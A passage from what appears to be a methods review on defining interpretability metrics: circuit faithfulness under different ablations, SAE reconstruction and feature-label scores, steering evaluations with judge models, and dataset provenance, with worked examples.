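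The baseline's value depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues retested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all of the model's activations with means, the model chose the right sport about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because the new activations favored a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under this ablation, but far higher under mean ablation. This doesn't refute the original study, which looked for where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to find the whole circuit.

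A baseline can also remove more than the test does. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests a circuit made of MLP neurons. The test ablates only the neurons outside the circuit from layer 16 on, and leaves all attention heads and earlier neurons running. The baseline ablates all the heads and all the neurons. An empty set of later neurons could score well above zero, because the heads and earlier neurons would still be working. Readers would need the score of that empty set to know how much the chosen neurons add.

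### Six choices that specify an ablation

The definition also includes the ablation. Miller and colleagues break it down into six choices, and the last column of the table below lists the choices used to get the 87% figure.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity: the units of the circuit | Layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, SAE features | Attention heads |
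| Component: what to overwrite | A node (a unit's whole output), an edge (what one unit receives from another), or a whole path from input to output | Nodes |
| Value: what to put there | Zeros, noise, a mean, or the activation from another prompt (resampling) | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only specific ones | Specific ones |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Destroy |
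| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

The seven earlier studies they compared all used different methods. Three patched clean activations into the circuit, and four overwrote everything outside it. Only Wang and colleagues used mean activations. Some of the methods were similar. Conmy and colleagues' 2023 work on finding circuits automatically and Hanna and colleagues' 2023 study of how GPT-2 compares years differ only in whether they overwrite edges or paths.

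These choices can move the IOI circuit's score from 87% to above 100% or below zero. The score dropped when Miller and colleagues switched from mean to resample ablation, but the drop was statistically significant only when they ablated nodes (p = 0.00001), not edges. With the original ablation, the circuit scored consistently higher on sentences that name the subject first ("John and Mary … John") than on those that name the indirect object first, so the score also depends on the mix of the two orders in the test set.

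Some of these choices follow from the claim about the circuit. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should test it by ablating edges, and that those who specify the positions where components act should ablate the other positions too. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) described a circuit for completing Python documentation in terms of edges and positions, but tested it by ablating whole nodes at every position. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. Restricting the circuit to its stated positions gave low scores, which suggests that the model also performs important computation at other positions.

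Granularity includes how many layers researchers change at once. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers together and found a strong peak in the middle of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. Restoring them together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high, so the peak reflects the layers' combined effect and may overstate the role of any one layer.

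### Corrupted prompts and the direction of patching

When the replacement value comes from another run, the paper should define that run too. In 2023, researchers commonly corrupted a prompt either by adding large random noise to the model's internal representation of the key words or by replacing those words with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods gave different results on the same model. In factual recall, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise. On IOI, with probability as the metric, word replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, while noise detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads.

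Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise breaks the model's mechanism as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. After word replacement, they showed the same attention pattern with the names swapped, but after noise they split their attention between the two names (26% and 21%). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean activations recovered the full logit difference after word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they tested models of at most 6 billion parameters.

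Researchers have since mostly followed their advice to replace words rather than add noise. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that noise had not been used much recently, partly because its effect is very sensitive to the amount added. The advice doesn't specify which words to replace. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the subject, they missed most of the name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every combination of method and metric found all three name movers.

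Each corruption reveals only the components that respond to the difference between the original and corrupted prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that, in the prompt "John and Mary … John", changing the last name to "Alice" isolates the components specific to IOI, such as those that detect a repeated name. Changing all three names also affects the components that carry the names, so it is better suited to confirming a complete circuit.

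The direction of patching matters because components depend on each other. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example in which component C produces the answer and needs correct input from both A and B. If researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt and restore one component at a time, they find only C, because restoring either A or B alone leaves the other corrupted and the answer wrong. If they run the model on a clean prompt and corrupt one component at a time, they find all three, because each corruption breaks the answer.

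If C needs only one of A and B, the results are reversed. Restoring either A or B repairs the answer, but corrupting only one changes nothing because the other is enough. The backup heads in the IOI circuit behave like this, but backups usually compensate only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up about 70% of the loss, so corrupting the original component still had a visible effect.

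Restoring activations can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an early head combines information about the two words and a later neuron uses the combination to produce the answer. Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the information the head combined. A paper could correctly report that the neuron's activation is sufficient, but readers might wrongly conclude that the head is unnecessary.

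Tests of whole circuits also depend on direction. Researchers can run a clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run a corrupted prompt and restore everything inside it. Both test whether the output resembles the full model's, but Miller and colleagues point out that the second lets clean information travel from the circuit through connections outside it. The first is therefore the stricter test of whether the circuit's connections are enough.

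Papers from 2026 often add a test that removes the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running, but its name and scale vary. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and excessive agreement with users, gives formulas for both tests. On its removal test, a circuit scores 1 if removing it does as much damage as corrupting everything. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls a score on a similar scale "kill". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls the corresponding score "completeness", with a perfect value of 0. Wang and colleagues' completeness test differs from all of these because it removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model.

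### How the MIB benchmark fixes its metrics

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to make scores comparable by fixing these choices for everyone in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its track for methods that find circuits has four tasks, including IOI, and four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt is paired with a fixed corrupted prompt, which they call its counterfactual. To test a circuit, they run the clean prompt and overwrite everything outside the circuit with activations from the counterfactual. They measure the logit difference between the right answers to the two prompts, following Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, and convert it to faithfulness with the baseline formula above.

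Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals: finding components that help the model perform a task, and finding every component that affects the task, including those that hurt performance. They therefore define two scores. Both use the faithfulness f(k) of circuits that contain at most a share k of the model's edges:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR):** the area under f(k) as k goes from 0 to 1. Higher is better.
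- **Circuit-model distance (CMD):** the area between f(k) and 1, or ∫|1 − f(k)| dk. Zero is best.

A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, which can raise its CPR but worsens its CMD.

Mueller and colleagues approximate the areas by testing circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges and joining the points with straight lines. This avoids choosing a single circuit size but gives large circuits most of the weight. The widths of the intervals imply that circuits with 20% or more of the edges determine about 85% of either score, and circuits with 1% or less determine about 1.4%. This is a serious drawback because most researchers want small circuits. *Slaying the Hydra*, which describes CPR and CMD as the usual summaries of faithfulness, adds a score that gives small circuits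 more weight.

Readers also need reference values to interpret the scores. Circuits that recovered nothing until they included the whole model would have a CMD of about 0.75, and randomly chosen circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75. The best methods score about 0.02 for GPT-2 small on IOI. CPR has no fixed upper limit, and circuits that matched the model exactly at every size would score 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a highest CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small on IOI in a competition that used the benchmark.

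The method with a CPR of 2.43 has a CMD of 0.03 for the same model and task. The two scores must come from different circuits, because CMD is always at least CPR minus 1, so circuits with a CPR of 2.43 have a CMD of at least 1.43. Presumably the researchers ranked edges by their positive effect for one score and by the size of their effect in either direction for the other. A reader who saw both scores under one method's name could easily think that a single circuit had achieved both.

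Papers that use a fixed benchmark still need to specify other details. The formula for f does not show whether to average over prompts before dividing. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues use a counterfactual called ABC, which replaces the second mention of the subject with a third name and keeps the first two names. Wang and colleagues used the same label for prompts with three new names. Under Heimersheim and Nanda's analysis, these corruptions test different things. An ABC prompt also has no single right answer, so "the difference between the right answers to the two prompts" doesn't specify which name's logit to subtract.

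### A standard metric or one that fits the question

Standard metrics prevent researchers from choosing, perhaps without noticing, the version that makes their circuit look best, and let them compare methods on equal terms. MIB also calculates participants' final scores on a private test set, which for IOI uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

The objection is that researchers use different ablations to answer different questions, so a single standard would leave some of those questions out. Miller and colleagues make this argument with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program with another team's software. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position number. Positions are the same in every prompt, so overwriting this connection with its activation from another prompt changes nothing,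 and the connection appears unnecessary. Overwriting it with zeros destroys the position number, so the connection appears essential.

Conmy and colleagues had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this network against a reference circuit that included the connection, although the algorithms used resampling or an approximation of it. None fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues removed the connection from the reference circuit, adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, and found that all three could recover the circuit perfectly. Even when the program is fully known, the correct circuit depends on the choice of ablation.

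MIB's results show the same dependence in language models. For GPT-2 small on IOI, one method had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched for circuits using counterfactual activations and 0.29 when it used mean activations. Mueller and colleagues expected a gap like this because the first search more closely resembles the benchmark's test. The gap is therefore weak evidence that searching with mean activations finds worse circuits in general.

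Neither ablation is always the more demanding one. Resampling lowered the scores of the IOI circuit, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models trained so that most of their weights are zero, reports the opposite. In early experiments, activation patching made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying. The study uses mean ablation because it led to more complete circuits.

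Sometimes the choice of replacement value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies how a model picks up a rule from examples of addition in which every answer is one too high. Ablating certain heads made the model return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zeros, means or activations chosen for each prompt. This agreement is good evidence for the paper's conclusion, but accuracy was 0% or 100% in every version, so it could not have revealed smaller differences. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses zero ablation, notes that zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, and repeats the main experiments with means.

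The objection holds for individual circuits, because the ablation has to match the paper's claim. It is less convincing for new circuit-finding methods, where readers mainly want to know whether one method beats another. A paper can report its own metric first and a standard one next to it, which usually requires only some extra model runs.

Fixed cutoffs are harder to defend. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, a rule it takes from earlier work. In its refusal experiments, the corrupted run uses the same harmful prompt as the clean run, but with one direction removed from the model's activations. Recovering 85% of that gap is not equivalent to recovering 85% of the gap between two IOI prompts, though both circuits would pass the cutoff.

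### A definition that another team can recompute

A full definition takes less than a page. For the 26-head IOI circuit, it could read as follows, with an invented set of prompts:

1. **Model:** Use GPT-2 small with the weights that OpenAI released, in 32-bit precision and with dropout off.
2. **Prompts:** Use all 1,000 clean prompts in the released test file. Half name the subject first. Keep the prompts that the model gets wrong. For each template, the file also has 100 corrupted prompts of the same length in tokens, with three names that do not appear in the clean prompts.
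3. **Output:** At the last token of the prompt, take the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Each name is one token, including the space before it.
4. **Full model:** Run the clean prompts without changes and average the logit difference. Call this L_full.
5. **Circuit:** Run the clean prompts again. At every position, overwrite what each attention head adds to the residual stream, unless the released circuit file lists that head at that position. The replacement is the head's mean output at the same position over the corrupted prompts from the same template. Let the MLPs and all other parts of the model run normally. Call the average logit difference L_circuit.
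6. **Baseline:** Repeat step 5, but overwrite all the heads at all positions. Call the average L_empty.
7. **Score:** Compute 100 × (L_circuit − L_empty) ÷ (L_full − L_empty). Do not cap scores above 100 or below 0. Report the three averages with the score.

Steps 5 and 6 cover all six of Miller and colleagues' choices, and step 7 fixes the order of averaging. Readers can compute other versions of the score from the three averages. If L_full is 3.5, L_circuit is 3.0 and L_empty is 0.2, the score is 84.8%. Without the baseline, as in Wang and colleagues' version, it would be 85.7%, so with a cutoff of 85% the circuit would pass only without the baseline.

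## Defining scores for learned features and for steering

Scores for SAEs depend on baselines too. Researchers also have to show that an SAE represents the language model's activations well, that its features mean what their labels suggest and, if they steer with a feature, that the output changes as intended.

### How well an SAE represents the activations

For an activation vector x, the SAE's feature activations f and its reconstruction x̂ are:

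f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space, and the number of columns is the dictionary size. Papers usually report three numbers.

| Score | Definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Average number of features with an activation above zero, per token | How the count varies, and whether a few features are always active |
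| Reconstruction error (MSE) | Average of ‖x − x̂‖² | The scale of the activations |
| Loss recovered | (L_ablated − L_SAE) ÷ (L_ablated − L_model) | What "ablated" means |

In the last row, L is the model's loss, the average of −ln(probability of the actual next token). L_model is the loss of the unchanged model, L_SAE is the loss when x̂ replaces x, and L_ablated is the loss when an uninformative vector replaces x.

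An L0 of 50 can mean that exactly 50 features are active on every token, as in TopK SAEs, or that the count varies widely around an average of 50. It can also include features that are almost always active. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found that some features in Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, were active on over 90% of tokens. One, labeled as being about climate change, was active on 96.67%. Such a feature adds almost 1 to L0 but carries little information about any particular token, so papers should also report how often individual features are active.

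MSE depends on the scale of the activations. If they were all twice as large and the SAE reconstructed them equally well, the MSE would be four times as large. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) lists an MSE of 2.72 for an SAE on GPT-2 small and 1.72 for one on Gemma 2 2B, but we can't tell from these numbers which SAE is better. Dividing the MSE by the variance of the activations makes such comparisons more meaningful.

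Leask and colleagues also report loss recovered with two baselines, zeros and means, for SAEs they trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

| Dictionary size | MSE | Loss recovered, zero ablation | Loss recovered, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Some invented losses show how the smallest SAE can get both of its percentages. Suppose the model's loss is 3.50, and the SAE raises it to 4.18. If overwriting the activations with zeros raises the loss to 11.50, the SAE recovers (11.50 − 4.18) ÷ (11.50 − 3.50) = 91.5%. Overwriting the activations with their mean does less damage. If that raises the loss to 8.98, the same SAE recovers (8.98 − 4.18) ÷ (8.98 − 3.50) = 87.6%.

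If one paper tested the 768-feature SAE against zeros and another tested the 1,536-feature SAE against means, both would report 91.5%, although the larger SAE is better on every measure in the table. The larger SAE is less sparse, with an L0 of 39.5 compared with 35.2, but the table doesn't include sparsity.

The wording of a definition can also reverse the score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes loss recovered as the increase in loss caused by the SAE divided by the increase caused by replacing the activations with zeros. Read literally, this is the share of the loss that the SAE fails to recover, which is 8.5% in the example above.

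Papers can prevent both kinds of confusion by reporting the three losses, which also show how much the SAE worsens the model's predictions. With the invented numbers, an SAE that recovered 98% against zeros would still add 0.16 to the loss, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the actual next token by about 15%.

### Scoring a feature's description

SAEs often have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers get language models to write the labels and test them. The procedure usually has five steps:

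1. Run the language model and the SAE over a large amount of text, and record where each feature is active.
2. Choose the features to score, and collect passages in which each one is active.
3. Show these passages to an explainer model, which writes a short description, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms".
4. Give the description and some new passages to a scorer model, which predicts where the feature is active.
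5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

The scorer's task varies by method. In simulation, it predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, it picks out the passages that contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

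Heap and colleagues score fuzzing by AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random active example above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) calls its score "average precision", but its formula is for accuracy, the share of correct predictions. The two metrics have different chance levels. If a feature is active in 20% of the test passages, a scorer that always answers "inactive" gets an accuracy of 80%, while a random ranking gets an average precision of about 20%.

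A reader needs the following details to interpret a score:

- the explainer and scorer models, with their exact versions and any compression (Heap and colleagues used a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B for both jobs);
- the full prompts for both models;
- the number of features scored and how the researchers chose them;
- the number of passages per feature, and whether they came from the feature's strongest activations or its whole range;
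- the scoring rule, the proportion of active examples and the chance level.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports several of these in a few sentences. It recorded activations over 10 million tokens and used 50 active examples per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. It also compares accuracy across strong and weak activations, which is useful because a description may fit only the strong ones.

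A label that scores well can still be wrong about rare inputs. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to coffee" that was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the token "coff". When they suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Random test passages would rarely include the word "coffin", so the score would probably not reflect the mistake.

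Labels also distinguish similar features poorly. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in a single layer and chose ten words or phrases to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for "references to cafés and coffee culture". The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. They also found three features in different layers with the same label, "references to coffee", that responded to different words and had different effects in steering. Papers should therefore identify a feature by its SAE, layer and number, and give the label only as a description.

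### A random model as a baseline

Heap and colleagues tested whether automated interpretability scores can distinguish a trained model from one with random weights. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of the same models:

- **Re-randomised:** they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix. In one version they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and in another they randomised those too.
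- **Untrained:** they used the saved weights from before training began.
- **Control:** they kept the trained weights but replaced every input token's embedding with fresh noise, so that the same word looked different each time.

They scored 100 randomly chosen features per SAE by fuzzing. The control scored close to chance, as expected. The random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, and at the largest model size their scores overlapped with the trained model's. The gap between random and trained models was wider at small sizes, which fits the finding by Bricken and colleagues (2023) that the scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

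A random transformer still passes on information about each input token, so an SAE can find features that respond to single tokens, and these are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked for this by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, which is zero if all the activation falls on one token and higher when it is spread more widely. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. The descriptions may be accurate in both cases, but many of those for the random models describe individual words.

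This result makes a high average score weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Because it concerns averages, it doesn't show that any particular feature of a trained model is trivial. A paper that relies on such a score should also report the score for a random version of the model, using the same SAE settings and scoring procedure. It should specify how the researchers randomised the weights, because on several measures the re-randomised models resembled the trained ones more than the untrained models did.

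Entropy is useful only alongside other scores, because the noise control also had high entropy. Loss recovered is not informative here, because a random model predicts text very badly whether or not the SAE replaces its activations. The main objection to the baseline is that it requires training extra SAEs. For a large model, it seems reasonable to run the baseline on only one or two layers.

### Dictionary size and training seed

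To test whether SAEs recover a fixed set of features, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

Leask and colleagues found that 657 (43%) of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest SAE had no match in the smallest. Adding these features to the smallest SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they carried information that it lacked. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where this feature was active, error rose by 0.589 in the smallest SAE and by 0.293 in the second-smallest.

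Larger dictionaries also combine concepts that smaller ones keep separate. If a small SAE has features for "blue" and "square", a larger one may have a single feature for "blue square", because using one feature instead of two makes the representation sparser. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 feature directions of a larger SAE. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic directions. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts related to science, famous people, Germany and other topics.

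They then gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to choose the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave much of the features unexplained.

These results mean that any claim about features depends on dictionary size. A researcher who finds no feature for X may simply have used too small a dictionary, and a feature for Einstein may appear only in a large one. Leask and colleagues do not recommend one best size, and when they used single features to classify text, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied with the dataset. Researchers should therefore report the size, say why they chose it and, if they can, repeat the main result with another size.

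The training seed seems to matter less. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the features had a match. That is reassuring for averages over thousands of features, but researchers writing about one feature should check that it also appears with another seed. Papers should also report the matching threshold, because Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after exploring the data.

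### What a steering score measures

Steering needs its own scores because automated interpretability scores describe what activates a feature, not what the feature does to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score, which measures how well the tokens the feature promotes match the text that activates it, and an output score, which measures how well those tokens match the feature's effect on generated text. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

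Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, introduced SteerScope, a set of tests that they applied to 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. Some of the methods steer activations, and others are baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning. For 500 concepts, a judge model (GPT-4o-mini) reads the responses to ordinary instructions and gives three scores from 0 to 2:

- **Concept expression (C):** whether the target concept is absent, partly present or clearly present.
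- **Instruction relevance (I):** whether the response is on the topic of the instruction.
- **Fluency (F):** whether the response reads naturally.

Yang and colleagues combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), and set the result to zero if any score is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A completely incoherent response gets 0, even if it is full of the concept.

The order of averaging matters here, as it does for circuits. Suppose one response scores 2, 2 and 0, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. Both have an overall score of 0, so the average is 0. Averaging each of the three scores across responses first gives 1, 2 and 1, and an overall score of 1.2, even though neither response was good. Yang and colleagues avoid this by combining the scores for each response before averaging.

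Side effects are unintended changes relative to the unsteered model on the same prompts. SteerScope has eleven measures of them, including relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues divide each change by the measure's range and average the results. A-PSR, a method that learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token, raised concept expression by 1.30 points on the larger model, with an average side effect of 0.12.

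An average like this can hide serious damage. If one measure fell from perfect to the worst possible and the other ten stayed the same, the average would be only 0.09. Improvements also cancel out declines. A model that produces nonsense could appear safer because it no longer gives usable answers to harmful requests. Yang and colleagues publish each measure separately, so readers can check for these problems.

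Their main finding is that no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing larger average side effects. They recalculated the averages with a million random sets of weights, and the conclusion held for over 99.8% of the sets on both models. When they drew weights that concentrated on a few measures, it held in 89% of cases for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. So the comparison doesn't depend much on equal weighting, but someone who cares about only one or two side effects might prefer a different method.

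### Strength, layer and token positions

Most steering methods use the formula h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation, v is the steering direction and α is the strength. Papers define strength in different ways, so the same value can produce very different interventions. The table below compares what a strength of 2 means under different definitions, using an invented feature that is inactive on the prompt and has a direction of length 1.5 and a largest recorded activation of 8.

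| What the strength multiplies | Length of the added vector |
|---|---|
| The feature's current activation, times its direction | 2 × 0 × 1.5 = 0 |
| The feature's direction | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |
| The direction, rescaled to length 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| The feature's largest activation, times its direction | 2 × 8 × 1.5 = 24 |

Ronge and colleagues say in their main text that they add the feature's own output multiplied by the coefficient, which would do nothing to an inactive feature, but their settings table says that the coefficient multiplies the feature's vector. Anyone replicating the study would need to know which description matches the code.

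Even a clear formula may not be enough if a paper doesn't report the length of the direction. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that every direction in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Gemma models, has length 1, while those in Llama Scope range from 0.87 to 2.14. Adding a vector of length 10 therefore requires multiplying the direction by 10 in Gemma Scope, but by 4.7 to 11.5 in Llama Scope, depending on the direction.

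*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) scales its steering by the feature's largest activation in a collection of reasoning text, so that text is part of the definition. The treatment of the special marker at the start of every input is also part of it, because activations on this marker can be orders of magnitude higher than those on ordinary words. Ronge and colleagues found a feature for monetary values with an activation of 156 on the marker. Papers also need to define what the sign of the steering strength means. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), negative strengths steer the model towards safety.

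Small changes in steering strength can change the result. Ronge and colleagues steered with a feature for the health effects of coffee and prompted the model with "My favorite drink is". At strength 5, the model completed the prompt with "coffee". At 6, the completion began with "a simple cup of hot tea", and at 8 the grammar started to break down. With a tennis feature, the favourite sport in the output changed from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. Each result is a single sampled continuation, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Still, a researcher who tested only one strength could have judged the coffee feature a success (at 5) or the tennis feature a failure (at 1).

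For this reason, a curve over many strengths is more informative than one score. A paper that reports one strength should explain how the researchers chose it. For some of their tests, Yang and colleagues picked the strength that gave each method its best overall score on the evaluation prompts, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look too good. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* avoided this problem by choosing the strength on five instructions and testing it on five others, though the sample is small. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tried several candidate SAE features and recorded the scores of the best one.

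The layer also affects the score. Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to cause chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones, although they did not measure this systematically. For methods that used a single layer, Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 in both of their models. That is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one, so a difference between the models could come from the relative depth of the steered layer as well as from model size.

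Methods also differ in which token positions they change. In SteerScope, some methods change every position except the starting marker, and another changes only a few positions at the beginning and end of the prompt. A-PSR acts at every layer. Strength 1 therefore means a different amount of intervention for each method, which is a good reason to compare their side effects at the same level of concept expression rather than at the same strength.

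### Judge models

A judge model's score depends on its instructions. Yang and colleagues print all three of their judge prompts. Their relevance score depends only on the response's topic, not on how informative it is, so a false answer about photosynthesis could get full marks for a question about photosynthesis. Their concept score excludes fluency and coherence, so a list of related words could get full marks too. Readers couldn't learn this from a paper that reported only "GPT-4o-mini rated relevance from 0 to 2."

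The judge's prompt also includes the description of the concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) tested new labels for SAE features, and scores rose for both feature steering and prompting. The paper notes that the new labels may simply have been clearer to the judge, but argues against this explanation because feature steering also mostly caught up with prompting on concept expression. That is reasonable evidence, but scoring the same responses with both the old and the new labels would be a more direct test.

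A judge model's scores need checking against human ratings. Yang and colleagues rely on a check from AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), which used the same judge model and rubrics. Five people each rated 30 responses from a Gemma 2 model. The judge agreed with the human raters only moderately (correlation 0.58), about as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.57).

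This is better evidence for comparisons between methods over hundreds of concepts, where random disagreements tend to average out, than for any single rating. A judge that is consistently more generous than people could also still correlate well with them. Yang and colleagues quote one figure for three different judgements, so the judge could be better at recognising a concept than at rating fluency. They also use the judge for responses to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, and the AxBench check is little evidence that it rates those accurately.

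Researchers should therefore report the judge's exact version, settings, full prompts and rubric, and its agreement with human raters on a sample of the study's outputs. They should also disclose any other use of the judge. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* builds its steering vectors from responses filtered with the same rubrics it uses to evaluate the steered model. If the judge is biased towards a certain format, for example, the vector may pick up that bias, which will then raise the steered model's score. A second judge or a small set of human ratings would help show whether the improvement is real.

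## Saying where the data came from and how it was chosen

Researchers derive circuits, features and steering vectors from particular text, and other text can give different results. Dataset provenance is the record of where the text came from and how the researchers generated, filtered, split and changed it. Even when an interpretability dataset is only a few hundred sentences built from a template, one example sentence doesn't describe it well enough.

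| Kind of data | What to record |
|---|---|
| Templated prompts | Templates, word lists, generator code and seed, the rule that pairs clean and corrupted prompts, limits on length in tokens |
| Existing benchmark | Version, subset and split, and any changes made to turn its questions into prompts |
| Prompts written by a model | The generating model's exact version, the full prompt it received, its decoding settings, how many outputs the researchers rejected and why |
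| Contrast pairs for steering or probing | How the two sides of a pair differ, where each side came from, the number of pairs, the token whose activations the researchers used |
| Training corpus of an SAE | Version, number of tokens, order or sampling of documents, tokenizer, length of each chunk, any chat formatting |
| Examples shown for a feature | The part of the corpus searched, the rule for picking examples, the number shown |

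For every kind of data, a paper should also give the licence, the number of examples before and after each filter, and which examples the researchers used to find the result and which they used to test it.

A dataset's name may not identify which version was used. The Pile, a large collection of English text, also exists in a version without its copyrighted parts. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a study of how training text affects SAEs, uses the name "The Pile" in its main text but "Pile-Uncopyrighted" in a figure caption. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) avoids this problem because its released code fixes the revision of every model, SAE, tokenizer, dataset and library.

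A good record can be short. Trott describes the text used to test attention heads in a few sentences, which name the corpus, say that it contains ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, state its licence, and link to the code and data. In *CircuitKIT*, users turn a dataset into a task by declaring templates over its columns, and this declaration can serve as part of the record. The toolkit can also infer which columns hold the prompts and answers, and researchers who use that option should report which columns it selected.

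Papers should report token limits separately because they can exclude whole groups of inputs. IOI studies usually require single-token names, which excludes names the tokenizer splits, often the less common ones. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, require the numbers in addition problems to be single tokens. Llama 3.1 has a single token for every whole number up to 999, but Qwen2.5 splits numbers into digits, so this rule allows sums for Llama 3.1 that it excludes for Qwen2.5.

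### Filters and the prompts they remove

Many studies keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 prompts correctly, and researchers count how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model.

| Prompts | Number | Same answer from circuit and model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 400 | 100 | 25% |
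| All | 1,000 | 640 | 64% |

Both 90% and 64% are legitimate scores. The 90% measures how well the circuit accounts for the model's successes, which suits a claim about how the model performs the task, while the 64% measures how well the circuit predicts the model's answers in general, including its mistakes. A reader who sees only the 90% can't work out the 64%, and may not be able to tell there was a filter without rerunning the code.

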